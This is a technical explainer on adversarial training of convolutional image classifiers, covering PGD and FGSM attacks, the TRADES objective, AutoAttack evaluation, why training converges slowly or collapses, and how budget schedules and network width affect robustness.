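# Adversarial training of convolutional networks: why it is harder to learn and how it changes the information a model extracts from inputs

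## What is adversarial training, and how does it differ from normal training?

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. Normal training fits the classifier to a set of labelled images as they are. Adversarial training first searches, within a fixed limit, for the change to each image that most increases the classifier's error, then fits the classifier to the altered image under its original label. Researchers developed the method between 2013 and 2017, and most work on the problem still builds on it, mainly because stronger attacks defeated so many of the alternatives. Adversarial training converges more slowly than normal training, and the resulting network usually classifies ordinary images less accurately.

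### How a convolutional network learns to classify

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A convolutional network passes this list through a stack of layers to compute one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Each convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The layer slides every filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. This produces a map of where a certain pattern occurs. Most networks then set the negative values to zero (a step called ReLU) and shrink the maps by pooling, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Later layers apply their own filters to these maps, and a final, fully connected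 layer combines the results into the class scores.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. A function called softmax first converts the network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss, usually cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so it is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and large when it is near 0. The gradient of the loss contains one slope per weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. An update moves every weight a small step against its slope, and training repeats this over batches of images many thousands of times. The same calculus also gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, with the weights held fixed. Most attacks depend on these pixel slopes, which normal training does not use.

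Four image datasets recur in this literature. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. A simple network is enough for MNIST. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses one with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, each followed by pooling, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. For the other datasets, researchers mostly use ResNets, which are deep networks with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, and WideResNets, which have more filters per layer. WRN-34-10, for example, is a WideResNet with 34 layers and ten times the basic width.

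### Adversarial examples and the budget

If a network correctly classifies an image x as y, an adversarial example is a second image x′ that lies within a distance ε of x, has pixel values in the legal range, and gets a different class from the network. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The l-2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An l-2 budget of 0.5 could be used entirely on one value or spread evenly over all 3,072, changing each by only about 2.3 brightness steps.

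The usual perturbation budgets are 8/255 (l-infinity) or 0.5 (l-2) for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 (l-infinity) for ImageNet. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fixed these values for their public leaderboard in *RobustBench*. Changes within the budget are not supposed to alter what the picture shows, but this holds only roughly. From a small human study, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated that about a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label.

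### Finding the worst change

The cheapest attack uses a single gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the weights and L is the loss. The attack computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, then changes each value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. This would be the best possible attack if the loss were a linear function of the pixels. In a deep network the loss is only approximately linear, and the approximation fails when the step is large enough.

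Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point, and move every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project: wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

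In symbols, with Π for the projection, one step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. For an l-2 budget, the step follows the gradient rather than its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε. Bartoldson and colleagues use a typical recipe for training at 8/255, with ten steps of 2/255 each.

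### The min-max objective

Normal training looks for the weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as the same search with an attack inside it:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of { the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the worst change δ for the current weights, and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, for every batch, the program freezes the weights, runs PGD on each image, and then makes an ordinary weight update on the altered images. It has to rerun the attack for each batch because the worst change depends on the weights, which the previous update changed. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to normal training. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) treats normal training as this special case.

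PGD is a local search, so it might miss much worse changes elsewhere within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different places, but their losses were close together, with no outliers. This makes it unlikely that another gradient-based search would find a far worse change, though it does not rule it out. Another possible problem is that the worst image shifts after each weight update, so an update computed at the old one might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that it does when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Networks with ReLU and max-pooling are not smooth, and PGD is not exact, so the theorem applies only as a guide. In the experiments, the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

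The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a normal update takes about as much computation as three forward passes through the network, while an update with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss (described below) takes about as much as 27.

### A worked linear example

Suppose a model with two inputs predicts a label of +1 or −1 from the sign of the score w·x. If y is the true label, the margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right, and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). For w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5) and y = 1, the margin is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1.5, and the loss is 0.20.

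Now allow an l-infinity attack of size 0.25. The first weight is positive, so the attack lowers the first input to 0.75. The second weight is negative, so it raises the second input to 0.75. The margin drops to 2 × 0.75 − 0.75 = 0.75 and the loss rises to 0.39. The drop is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.25 × 3, and it would be the same for any x. Liu and colleagues give the general form of the loss under attack:

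log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖))

For an l-infinity budget, ‖w‖ is the sum of absolute weights. For an l-2 budget it is the ordinary length of w, here about 2.24. (The version that Goodfellow and colleagues printed is correct only for y = 1.)

Suppose the model gains a third, weakly informative input with value 0.1 and weight 1. On the clean image, the margin rises from 1.5 to 1.6 and the loss falls to 0.18. Under attack, the input still adds 0.1 to the margin, but the attack subtracts 0.25 through it, so the margin falls from 0.75 to 0.6 and the loss rises to 0.44. With ten such inputs, the clean margin is 2.5 but the attacked margin is −0.75, so the model gets the attacked image wrong. Normal training would put weight on all ten, while adversarial training would drop them because each adds less to the margin than the attack can subtract through it.

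Images have thousands of inputs, so the effect can be severe. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It made errors on 1.6% of clean digits and on 99% of digits attacked with a budget of 0.25. They also compared the attack's penalty with L1 weight decay, which adds the sum of absolute weights to the loss. Weight decay penalizes every weight however well the model performs, whereas the attack's penalty is inside the logistic function and can shrink once the margins are wide. If the model already fits its data poorly, the attack's penalty makes the fit worse.

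### TRADES and the weight beta

Many later methods replace the plain min-max objective with one from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They observed that the errors a classifier makes under attack come from two groups of images: those it gets wrong already, and those it gets right but which lie within ε of the boundary between classes. Their objective, TRADES, has a term for each:

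minimise over θ: the average of { L(f(x), y) + β · the maximum over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x′)) }

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The second term doesn't use the label, so the inner attack looks for the change that moves the prediction furthest from the clean prediction, whether or not the clean prediction was correct.

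The weight β controls how much the robustness term counts relative to the normal training loss. At β = 0, only normal training is left. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.3% accuracy on clean images and 26.5% under a PGD attack at β = 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5. Most of the gain in robustness came between β = 0.1 and β = 1, while clean accuracy kept falling through β = 5.

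### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images the network still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound, because the attack may miss changes that would fool the network. A weak attack misses more of them, and many published defences seemed robust because they were tested with weak attacks.

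*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces PGD's failures to find adversarial examples partly to its fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant doesn't change its predictions, but the predicted class's probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The paper introduces AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the previous ones. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that rescaling cannot affect. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the class, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so two laboratories testing the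 same network should get nearly the same result. In tests on more than 50 published models, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two, and the figure fell by more than 10% for 13 of them.

PGD can still give much higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. One network had a robust accuracy of 24.4% under PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while another had 28.7% under PGD and 10.4% under AutoAttack. The second network scored higher under PGD even though its accuracy under AutoAttack was about half that of the first. RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used benchmark of its kind, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Robust accuracies measured only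 with PGD deserve more suspicion, especially for an unfamiliar training method.

### How the method developed

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used a slow optimisation to find the smallest l-2 change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and it worked on every network they tried. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with different designs or training data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. When they mixed a constantly refreshed pool of these examples into the training of a small MNIST network, its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone. The search required too much computation to take this kind of training much further.

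The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues removed that obstacle. When they trained an MNIST network with an equal mix of clean and adversarial loss, its error fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on one-step adversarial examples and from 0.94% to 0.84% on clean digits. At this stage, adversarial training seemed to improve accuracy on both clean and adversarial inputs.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied one-step adversarial training to Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet. At a budget of 16/255, the resulting network classified 73.9% of one-step adversarial images correctly, compared with 29.5% for a normally trained one. But its accuracy fell to 1.5% under a multi-step attack of the same size. Some networks also did better on attacked images than on clean ones, because a one-step attack that uses the true label alters the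 image so simply and predictably that the network can learn to recognise the label from the alteration.

Mądry and colleagues trained against multi-step PGD instead and used larger networks. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% against 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. Their MNIST network reached 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under attack at a budget of 0.3. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 74%, measured with AutoAttack, a stricter test.

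## Why does adversarial training converge more slowly, and why does it sometimes fail?

Adversarial training takes several times as much computation per weight update as normal training, because each update requires running the attack. The network also needs more updates to reach a low training loss. The need for more updates is harder to explain, and the main explanations are also relevant to cases where training fails completely and the network gives every image the same scores.

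### The cost of one update

A forward pass through the network computes the class scores, and a backward pass computes slopes. A backward pass that finds the slopes for both the weights and the layers' inputs takes about as much work as two forward passes, which is why a normal update costs three in all. A backward pass that finds only the pixel slopes takes about as much as one. Bartoldson and colleagues break down the 27 passes of an update with a ten-step attack and the TRADES loss as follows:

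- Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a pixel-only backward pass, cost 20.
- One forward pass on the clean image, which gives the prediction that the attack tries to move away from, costs 1.
- Two forward passes for the loss, on the clean image and the attacked one, cost 2.
- The backward pass for the weights covers both images, so it costs 4.

Together these take nine times as much computation as a normal update, though a more careful program could reuse the clean prediction and save one pass. With the plain min-max loss, the attack takes 20 passes and the update takes 3, which is nearly eight times the computation of a normal update. Each further attack step adds two passes.

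Adversarial training can add less running time than counting passes through the network would suggest. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) timed a ResNet-50 on a single graphics card. One epoch (one pass through the training set) took 19.25 seconds with normal training and 123.85 seconds with a 20-step attack. That is 6.4 times as long, compared with the factor of about 14 expected from counting passes through the network. A normal epoch probably includes work that the attack does not repeat, such as loading images.

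### Why the gradient can jump

Gradient descent relies on the gradient at the current weights still being roughly right after a small step. Liu and colleagues showed that an attack undermines this. Suppose that, for a fixed image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights changes by at most L_θθ per unit of movement in the weights. Suppose also that, for fixed weights, it changes by at most L_θx per unit of change in the image. Then the gradients of the adversarial loss L_ε at two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, satisfy

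‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε L_θx

To prove it, let x₁ and x₂ be the worst-case images for θ₁ and θ₂. Moving the weights from θ₁ to θ₂ with the image fixed at x₁ changes the gradient by at most L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Swapping x₁ for x₂ with the weights fixed at θ₂ then changes it by at most 2ε L_θx, because both images lie within ε of the original and so are at most 2ε apart.

Normal training has only the first term, which shrinks to zero as the two settings of the weights approach each other. Adversarial training adds the second term, which does not shrink, so the gradient, unlike the loss, can change abruptly however small the step is. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering.

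The gradient jumps because the attack keeps only the worst image. If darkening a patch and brightening it raise the loss by almost the same amount, a tiny weight update can change which one raises it more, and the attack then switches to the other. The loss hardly changes, but the next update fits a different image.

The change in the gradient reaches this bound only if the two worst images lie at opposite ends of the perturbation budget. The bound also assumes a smooth network, but in a ReLU network the gradient jumps even without an attack, wherever a unit switches on or off. Liu and colleagues account for these jumps by adding two constants to the bound, alongside the term 2ε L_θx.

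### A model with one weight

Liu and colleagues illustrate the jump with a model that has a single weight θ, a single input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). An attack of size ε can move x anywhere from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The worst input is 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative. The slope of the loss therefore jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 as θ rises through zero.

| Budget ε | Slope just left of θ = 0 | Slope just right of θ = 0 | Weight that minimises the loss |
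|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | As negative as possible |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | As negative as possible |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

The gap between the two slopes equals ε. This is exactly the extra term in the bound, because L_θx is 0.5 at θ = 0.

At a budget of 0.6, gradient descent still moves θ in the correct direction, but once θ passes zero, each step is 0.2 times the learning rate instead of 0.5 times. At a budget of 1.2, the slope is negative when θ is below zero and positive when θ is above zero, so gradient descent moves θ toward zero from either side.

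However, the weight θ does not settle there. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of θ = 0.05, the first update moves θ to about −0.07. The next seven updates each raise it by about 0.01, until it is just above zero, and the one after that moves it to about −0.11. The weight stays close to its best value, but the slope never gets close to zero. Reducing the learning rate makes the jumps in θ smaller but does not change the slopes.

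For normal training with a smooth loss and suitably small steps, the gradient tends to zero. Liu and colleagues could prove only a weaker result for adversarial training. After enough updates, the probability that the gradient is larger than γεL_θx is less than 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), for any γ of at least 2. At γ = 2 this bound is 1, so it rules out nothing. It is one third at γ = 4 and about 5% at γ = 10. The theorem therefore allows large gradients at the end of training, in proportion to the budget, but experiments are needed to show whether they occur.

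### Collapse to a constant classifier

At a budget of 1.2, the attack can reverse the sign of the input, so any nonzero weight gives the one-weight model a higher loss under attack than guessing would. The loss is therefore lowest at θ = 0, where the model gives every input the same score.

The same thing happens in linear models with more classes. If all the weights are zero, every class gets the same probability, and with K classes the loss is log K, or 2.303 for ten classes. Liu and colleagues proved that zero weights minimise the adversarial loss once the budget is large enough. If the attack can set every pixel to zero, for example, a linear model without constant terms gives every class a score of zero whatever its weights are, so the adversarial loss cannot fall below log K.

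The proof does not carry over to deep networks, whose loss is not convex. But a deep network starts out close to a constant classifier, because its initial weights are small and random. Liu and colleagues computed the training loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten random settings of the weights. It averaged 2.3034 without an attack and 2.3071 with an attack of 8/255, both very close to log 10, the loss of a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability. A large attack budget makes it harder for training to leave this region.

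Deep ReLU networks can also stop learning because of dead units, which output zero for every training image. A dead unit cannot pass on an attack, so adversarial training favours such units. If every unit in a layer dies, that layer and the ones before it receive no gradient, so further updates cannot revive it. The later layers receive a constant input, so the network gives every training image the same scores. According to Liu and colleagues, this failure usually happens when the network is narrow and the perturbation budget is large.

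Narrow networks can fail in this way even when they have enough capacity for the task. Liu and colleagues trained LeNets, which are small convolutional networks, on MNIST with a budget of 0.4. Their standard version has 32 and 64 filters in its two convolutional layers. Two narrower versions, one with 8 and 16 filters and one with 4 and 8, failed to converge when trained at the full budget from the start. Both trained well when the budget rose gradually to 0.4, so good weights existed that training at the full budget from the start had not found.

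### Measurements of gradients and curvature

To see whether large budgets have these effects in practice, Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with budgets of up to 8/255 and LeNets on MNIST with budgets of up to 0.4. They recorded the gradient's size near the start and end of each run.

During the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, when the weights need to move, networks trained with a larger budget had smaller gradients. Their weights moved less far from where they started, and their error on attacked training images fell more slowly. During the last 2,000 updates, when the weights should be settling, networks trained with a larger budget had larger gradients, while normal training ended with gradients close to zero. The LeNets showed the same pattern over their first and last 500 updates.

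The large gradients at the end of training could also come from badly fitted images rather than jumping attacks. Liu and colleagues measured the gradients on small batches, where each badly fitted image contributes a sizeable gradient, even if these contributions cancel out over the whole training set. Adversarial training leaves many more badly fitted images than normal training, so it would produce larger batch gradients even if the loss were perfectly smooth.

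The curvature of the loss is similarly hard to interpret. Curvature is how fast the slope changes as the weights move. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes it in every direction, and each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature along the corresponding eigenvector. Liu and colleagues estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues after training and found that they increased with the budget. The increase remained after they corrected for differences in the overall size of the loss.

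Another of their results shows that part of this increase occurs without jumps. In a two-class linear model with weights of fixed length, an attack lowers each margin by ε. The curvature that an image contributes is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class after the attack. An image with a margin of 3 contributes 0.045 without an attack and 0.105 when the attack lowers its margin to 2. Normal training gives most images large margins, where the loss is nearly flat, and the attack moves them back to where the loss curves more.

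Liu and colleagues tested the jumps more directly. They moved the trained weights a short distance both ways along a single direction, attacked the training images at both points and compared the resulting changes to the images. The two attacks were very similar when the direction was random, but much less alike when it was the direction of greatest curvature, where robust error also rose sharply. So the worst-case images change quickly along the directions in which the loss curves most, but it is still unclear how much of the total curvature comes from these changes.

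### Whether a few images dominate the updates

A second account of the difficulty looks at how an attack with many steps builds up. Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, first analysed an attack that adds the raw gradient to the image at every step, multiplied by a step size α. Consider a direction in image space along which the loss has curvature λ, and let the slope in that direction be γ. One step moves the image by αγ, and the curvature then raises the slope to (1 + αλ)γ. After m steps the slope has grown to

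(1 + αλ)^m γ

With a step size of 0.1 and 20 steps, a curvature of 1 multiplies the slope by 6.7, and a curvature of 2 multiplies it by 38. The attack therefore bends towards the few most curved directions, more strongly as it takes more steps. With many very small steps, the factor becomes exp(βλ), where λ is the curvature and β is the step size times the number of steps.

Cheng and colleagues then asked what this does to training. They considered two classes and assumed that the attack does not switch any ReLU unit on or off. Under this assumption, the network's score is a linear function of the image near that image, and the loss curves in only one direction. The strength of the effect on an image depends on

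A = β · p(1 − p) · ‖slope of the score with respect to the image‖²

where p is again the probability of the correct class, this time before the attack. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, for an image on the boundary between the classes. For an image classified with 99% confidence it is about 0.01. So A is large for images about which the network is unsure and to which its score is very sensitive.

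An adversarial update changes how sensitive the score is to the image. In Cheng and colleagues' formula for this change, one term always reduces the sensitivity, which makes the network more robust. That term is proportional to exp(2A) − exp(A), which is about 4.7 at A = 1 and about 383 at A = 3. Other things being equal, an image with A = 3 therefore has about 80 times the effect of one with A = 1. If a few images with large A dominate each batch, and different ones do so in successive batches, the weights will swing back and forth. Such images, on which the network has low confidence, also appear in explanations of overfitting.

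The theory fits its own experiments fairly well. Cheng and colleagues trained 16 small networks on MNIST and compared the predicted change in sensitivity with the measured one. The average relative error was 0.097, although for some networks it reached 0.27. This average leaves out the worst-fitting 10% of the images, where units switching on or off made the measurement unstable. When the researchers prevented units from switching, the error almost disappeared. This confirms the algebra and shows that most of the error came from switching, which the theory ignores. In tests on two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG-11, also using MNIST, images with large A did have more influence on the weights, and the average update pointed mostly in their direction.

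More seriously, the theory describes a different attack from the one people use. It ignores the budget, which keeps the change to the image from growing exponentially. Cheng and colleagues justify this by noting that training often uses weak attacks that stop short of the limit. But the usual recipe for a budget of 8/255 takes ten steps of 2/255, and four steps in the same direction from the original image reach the limit. PGD also uses only the sign of the gradient, so a larger gradient doesn't move a pixel further.

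Cheng and colleagues also consider attacks of normalised size, as an approximation to PGD, and find that the imbalance between images becomes weaker. In the exponent, (1 − p)(2p − 1) replaces p(1 − p). The new factor is zero for an image on the boundary and reaches its maximum of 0.125, half the previous maximum, for an image classified with 75% confidence. Images classified with moderate confidence therefore matter most.

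Putting both the budget and the sign into the same simplified model removes the exponential. The score is linear, so PGD moves each pixel to its limit, as in the worked linear example. Suppose this lowers every margin by 2. The loss rises by 0.04 for an image whose margin drops from 5 to 3, but by 1 for an image whose margin drops from 1 to −1. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) argues that, more generally, images with higher clean loss also gain more loss under an equal budget. Its method therefore gives confidently classified images a larger budget.

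Yet images that the network classifies with low confidence also have more influence in normal training, because an image's influence on the weights is roughly proportional to 1 − p. Before the attack, the image with a margin of 1 has 40 times the influence of the image with a margin of 5. After the attack, it has only 15 times the influence. An attack that lowers all margins equally therefore makes the images' influence less unequal. A few images would dominate more than they do in normal training only if the network were much more sensitive to some images than to others. This may well be true of a deep network, but the MNIST tests did not measure it under a fixed budget.

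Cheng and colleagues offer another reason for the weights to oscillate. An attack that changes an input by δ adds a term to the loss that is quadratic in the weights and proportional to δ². This term makes the loss more curved, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' measurements, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that the largest eigenvalue increases. The effect must also be small at the usual budget for the layer that reads the pixels, since the square of 8/255 is only about 0.001. Cheng and colleagues' explanation of slow training on CIFAR-10 therefore has less support than that of Liu and colleagues.

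### Raising the budget gradually

If large budgets make it hard to leave the starting region, starting with a small budget should help. Liu and colleagues tested this with schedules that raise the budget from zero, either linearly or along a cosine curve. For CIFAR-10, both schedules reach 8/255 halfway through training and stay there. The table compares the linear schedule with a constant budget. Robust accuracy here is the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks they ran.

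| Network and budget | Clean accuracy, constant budget | Clean accuracy, rising budget | Robust accuracy, constant budget | Robust accuracy, rising budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST, 0.4 | 98.4% | 98.9% | 80.4% | 83.0% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.8% | 76.4% | 41.4% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 81.4% | 81.5% | 42.7% | 44.3% |

The improvements are mostly small. The largest is in the clean accuracy of VGG, an older type of network without shortcut connections, but its robust accuracy hardly changed. On MNIST, the schedules also worked over a wider range of learning rates, speeding up training when the rate was low and preventing it from diverging when the rate was high.

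Liu and colleagues also tried a periodic version, which restarts the schedule twice and averages the predictions of the three resulting networks. On ResNet-18, it reached 51.4% robust accuracy under the training attack, compared with 45.0% for a single network trained at a constant budget. Three networks trained with restarts at a constant budget already reached 51.0%, so very little of the gain came from changing the budget.

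Warming up the learning rate did not have the same effect as gradually raising the budget. On MNIST, Liu and colleagues kept the budget at 0.4 and raised the learning rate from zero over the first ten epochs. At the lowest rate they tried, this worked less well than raising the budget. At higher rates, some runs succeeded and others failed to converge. Smaller early steps should have solved the problem if overly large ones were its only cause, so the size of the budget itself seems to matter.

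In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) found that adversarial training on MNIST from random weights could not reduce the training loss once the budget exceeded about 0.35. Changing the architecture, optimiser or learning rate made little difference. But when they trained a network at 0.3 and then for five more epochs at 0.4, it classified 90% of images correctly under a PGD attack of 0.4, compared with 15% for a network trained only at 0.3. Raising the budget gradually from zero gave 91%.

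Shaeiri and colleagues also computed the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. The curve was convex for small budgets but not for large budgets with random initial weights, where gradient descent may have had no easy path to lower loss. When the initial weights came from training with a budget of 0.3, the curve for a budget of 0.4 was nearly convex. As with the narrow LeNets, the solution existed but was hard to reach from random initial weights.

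The threshold of 0.35 is not universal. Liu and colleagues successfully trained their standard LeNet at a constant 0.4, with a tenth of the learning rate that Shaeiri and colleagues normally used. The robust accuracies at large budgets should be treated with some caution because they come from PGD alone. Shaeiri and colleagues even trained networks on MNIST at budgets of 0.5 and above, where an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey and no classifier can beat guessing, so PGD must have failed to find that change.

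On CIFAR-10, the same approach reached its limit at a smaller budget. A ResNet-50 whose training budget was raised from 8/255 to 16/255 had 75% clean accuracy and 32% accuracy under a 16/255 attack. When the budget was raised from 8/255 to 32/255 instead, clean accuracy was 33% and accuracy under a 32/255 attack was 16%, compared with 10% for random guessing. A better starting point makes it possible to train at a large budget, but at 32/255 there is little accuracy to gain.

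### Starting from normal training

Wang and colleagues went further and used no attack at first, training networks normally for 20 epochs and then adversarially for 80. They compared these with networks trained adversarially for all 100 epochs. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73.0%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 36.2%. In two others, clean accuracy rose by 1.4 and 1.7 points, and robust accuracy rose by less than one point. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.4. Most of the robustness appeared within about five epochs of the switch to adversarial training.

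Normal epochs are much faster than adversarial ones, so substituting them also saves time. In the paper's measurements, replacing 10, 20 or 30 of the 100 epochs shortens training by 8%, 17% or 25%, respectively.

The baselines in these experiments are weak. The constant-budget ResNet-18 of Liu and colleagues kept 42.7% accuracy under the strongest of their attacks, well above 36%. The TRADES network of Wang and colleagues reached only 19.6% under AutoAttack. Improvements over a poorly tuned baseline may not carry over to a good one. Still, the early adversarial epochs required six times as much computation as normal ones and added almost nothing to the final robustness. This agrees with both the slow start that Liu and colleagues measured and the explanation that Wang and colleagues prefer, that a network learns basic features more easily from clean images and can then adapt them. The experiment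 does not distinguish between these two explanations.

Neither form of easy start works in every case. Shaeiri and colleagues found that at large budgets, starting from normally trained weights did not help, but starting from weights trained at a smaller budget did. Wang and colleagues tested a curriculum that strengthens the attack each time accuracy stops improving. Compared with plain adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy from 71.0% to 73.0% but lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.7% to 34.6%. Liu and colleagues had found higher robust accuracy with a gradually increasing budget, so the benefit probably depends on the schedule and the rest of the training setup.

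The normal phase also can't last too long. When Wang and colleagues varied its length, robust accuracy stayed at about 40% with up to 30 normal epochs out of 100, then fell to 39.1% with 40, 36.8% with 50 and 35.1% with 60. This suggests that the network needs 60 or 70 adversarial epochs to become as robust as it can, despite the quick gains after the switch. But some of the loss in robustness may come from the learning rate, which declined steadily over all 100 epochs, so a later switch also meant smaller steps during the adversarial phase.

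## Why does a robust network need more data and a larger model?

Even when adversarial training converges, the network may be too small to fit the attacked training images, or it may fit them and still fail on attacked test images. The first experiments suggested that the network's size was the main problem. On CIFAR-10, however, failure on attacked test images was a much larger problem than failure to fit the training images.

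### Early experiments on network size

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3. The smallest had 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers and 64 units in its fully connected layer. They kept doubling these numbers, and four doublings gave their standard network, described earlier. Normal training made even small networks accurate, but training against PGD made the small networks predict the same digit for every image. A constant prediction is right for only about one image in ten, but no attack can change it.

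The CIFAR-10 experiment compared a simple ResNet with a version that had ten times as many filters in most layers, and therefore roughly a hundred times as many weights. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Normal | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Wide | Normal | 95.2% | 3.5% |
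| Simple | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

With adversarial training, the extra width added 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy. With normal training, it added 2.5 points of clean accuracy. The wide network also fit the attacked training images better, reaching a lower loss on them.

The MNIST failures are weaker evidence about capacity than they seemed at the time. Liu and colleagues showed with narrow LeNets that a small network can fail because training does not find good weights, even though they exist.

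### Why the boundary can be more complex

A normal classifier has to put each training point on the correct side of its boundary, and a robust classifier has to do the same for every point within the budget of a training point. For an l-infinity budget in two dimensions, these points form a square around each training point.

Suppose one class has points at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the other has a point at (2, 1). The horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.8, a robust classifier must correctly classify the whole square around each point. The squares do not overlap, so such a classifier exists. But no straight line can separate the classes' squares, because the square around (2, 1) reaches down to a height of 0.2, while the squares on either side of it reach up to 0.8. Two vertical lines, at x = 1 and x = 3, separate the squares.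 A network needs two ReLU units to represent these lines, but none to represent the single horizontal line.

The extra complexity depends on the data. If the points lay far enough from the horizontal line, it would also separate the squares. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) describe a more general result, that a network needs more parameters as the limit on how fast its output can change with its input gets tighter.

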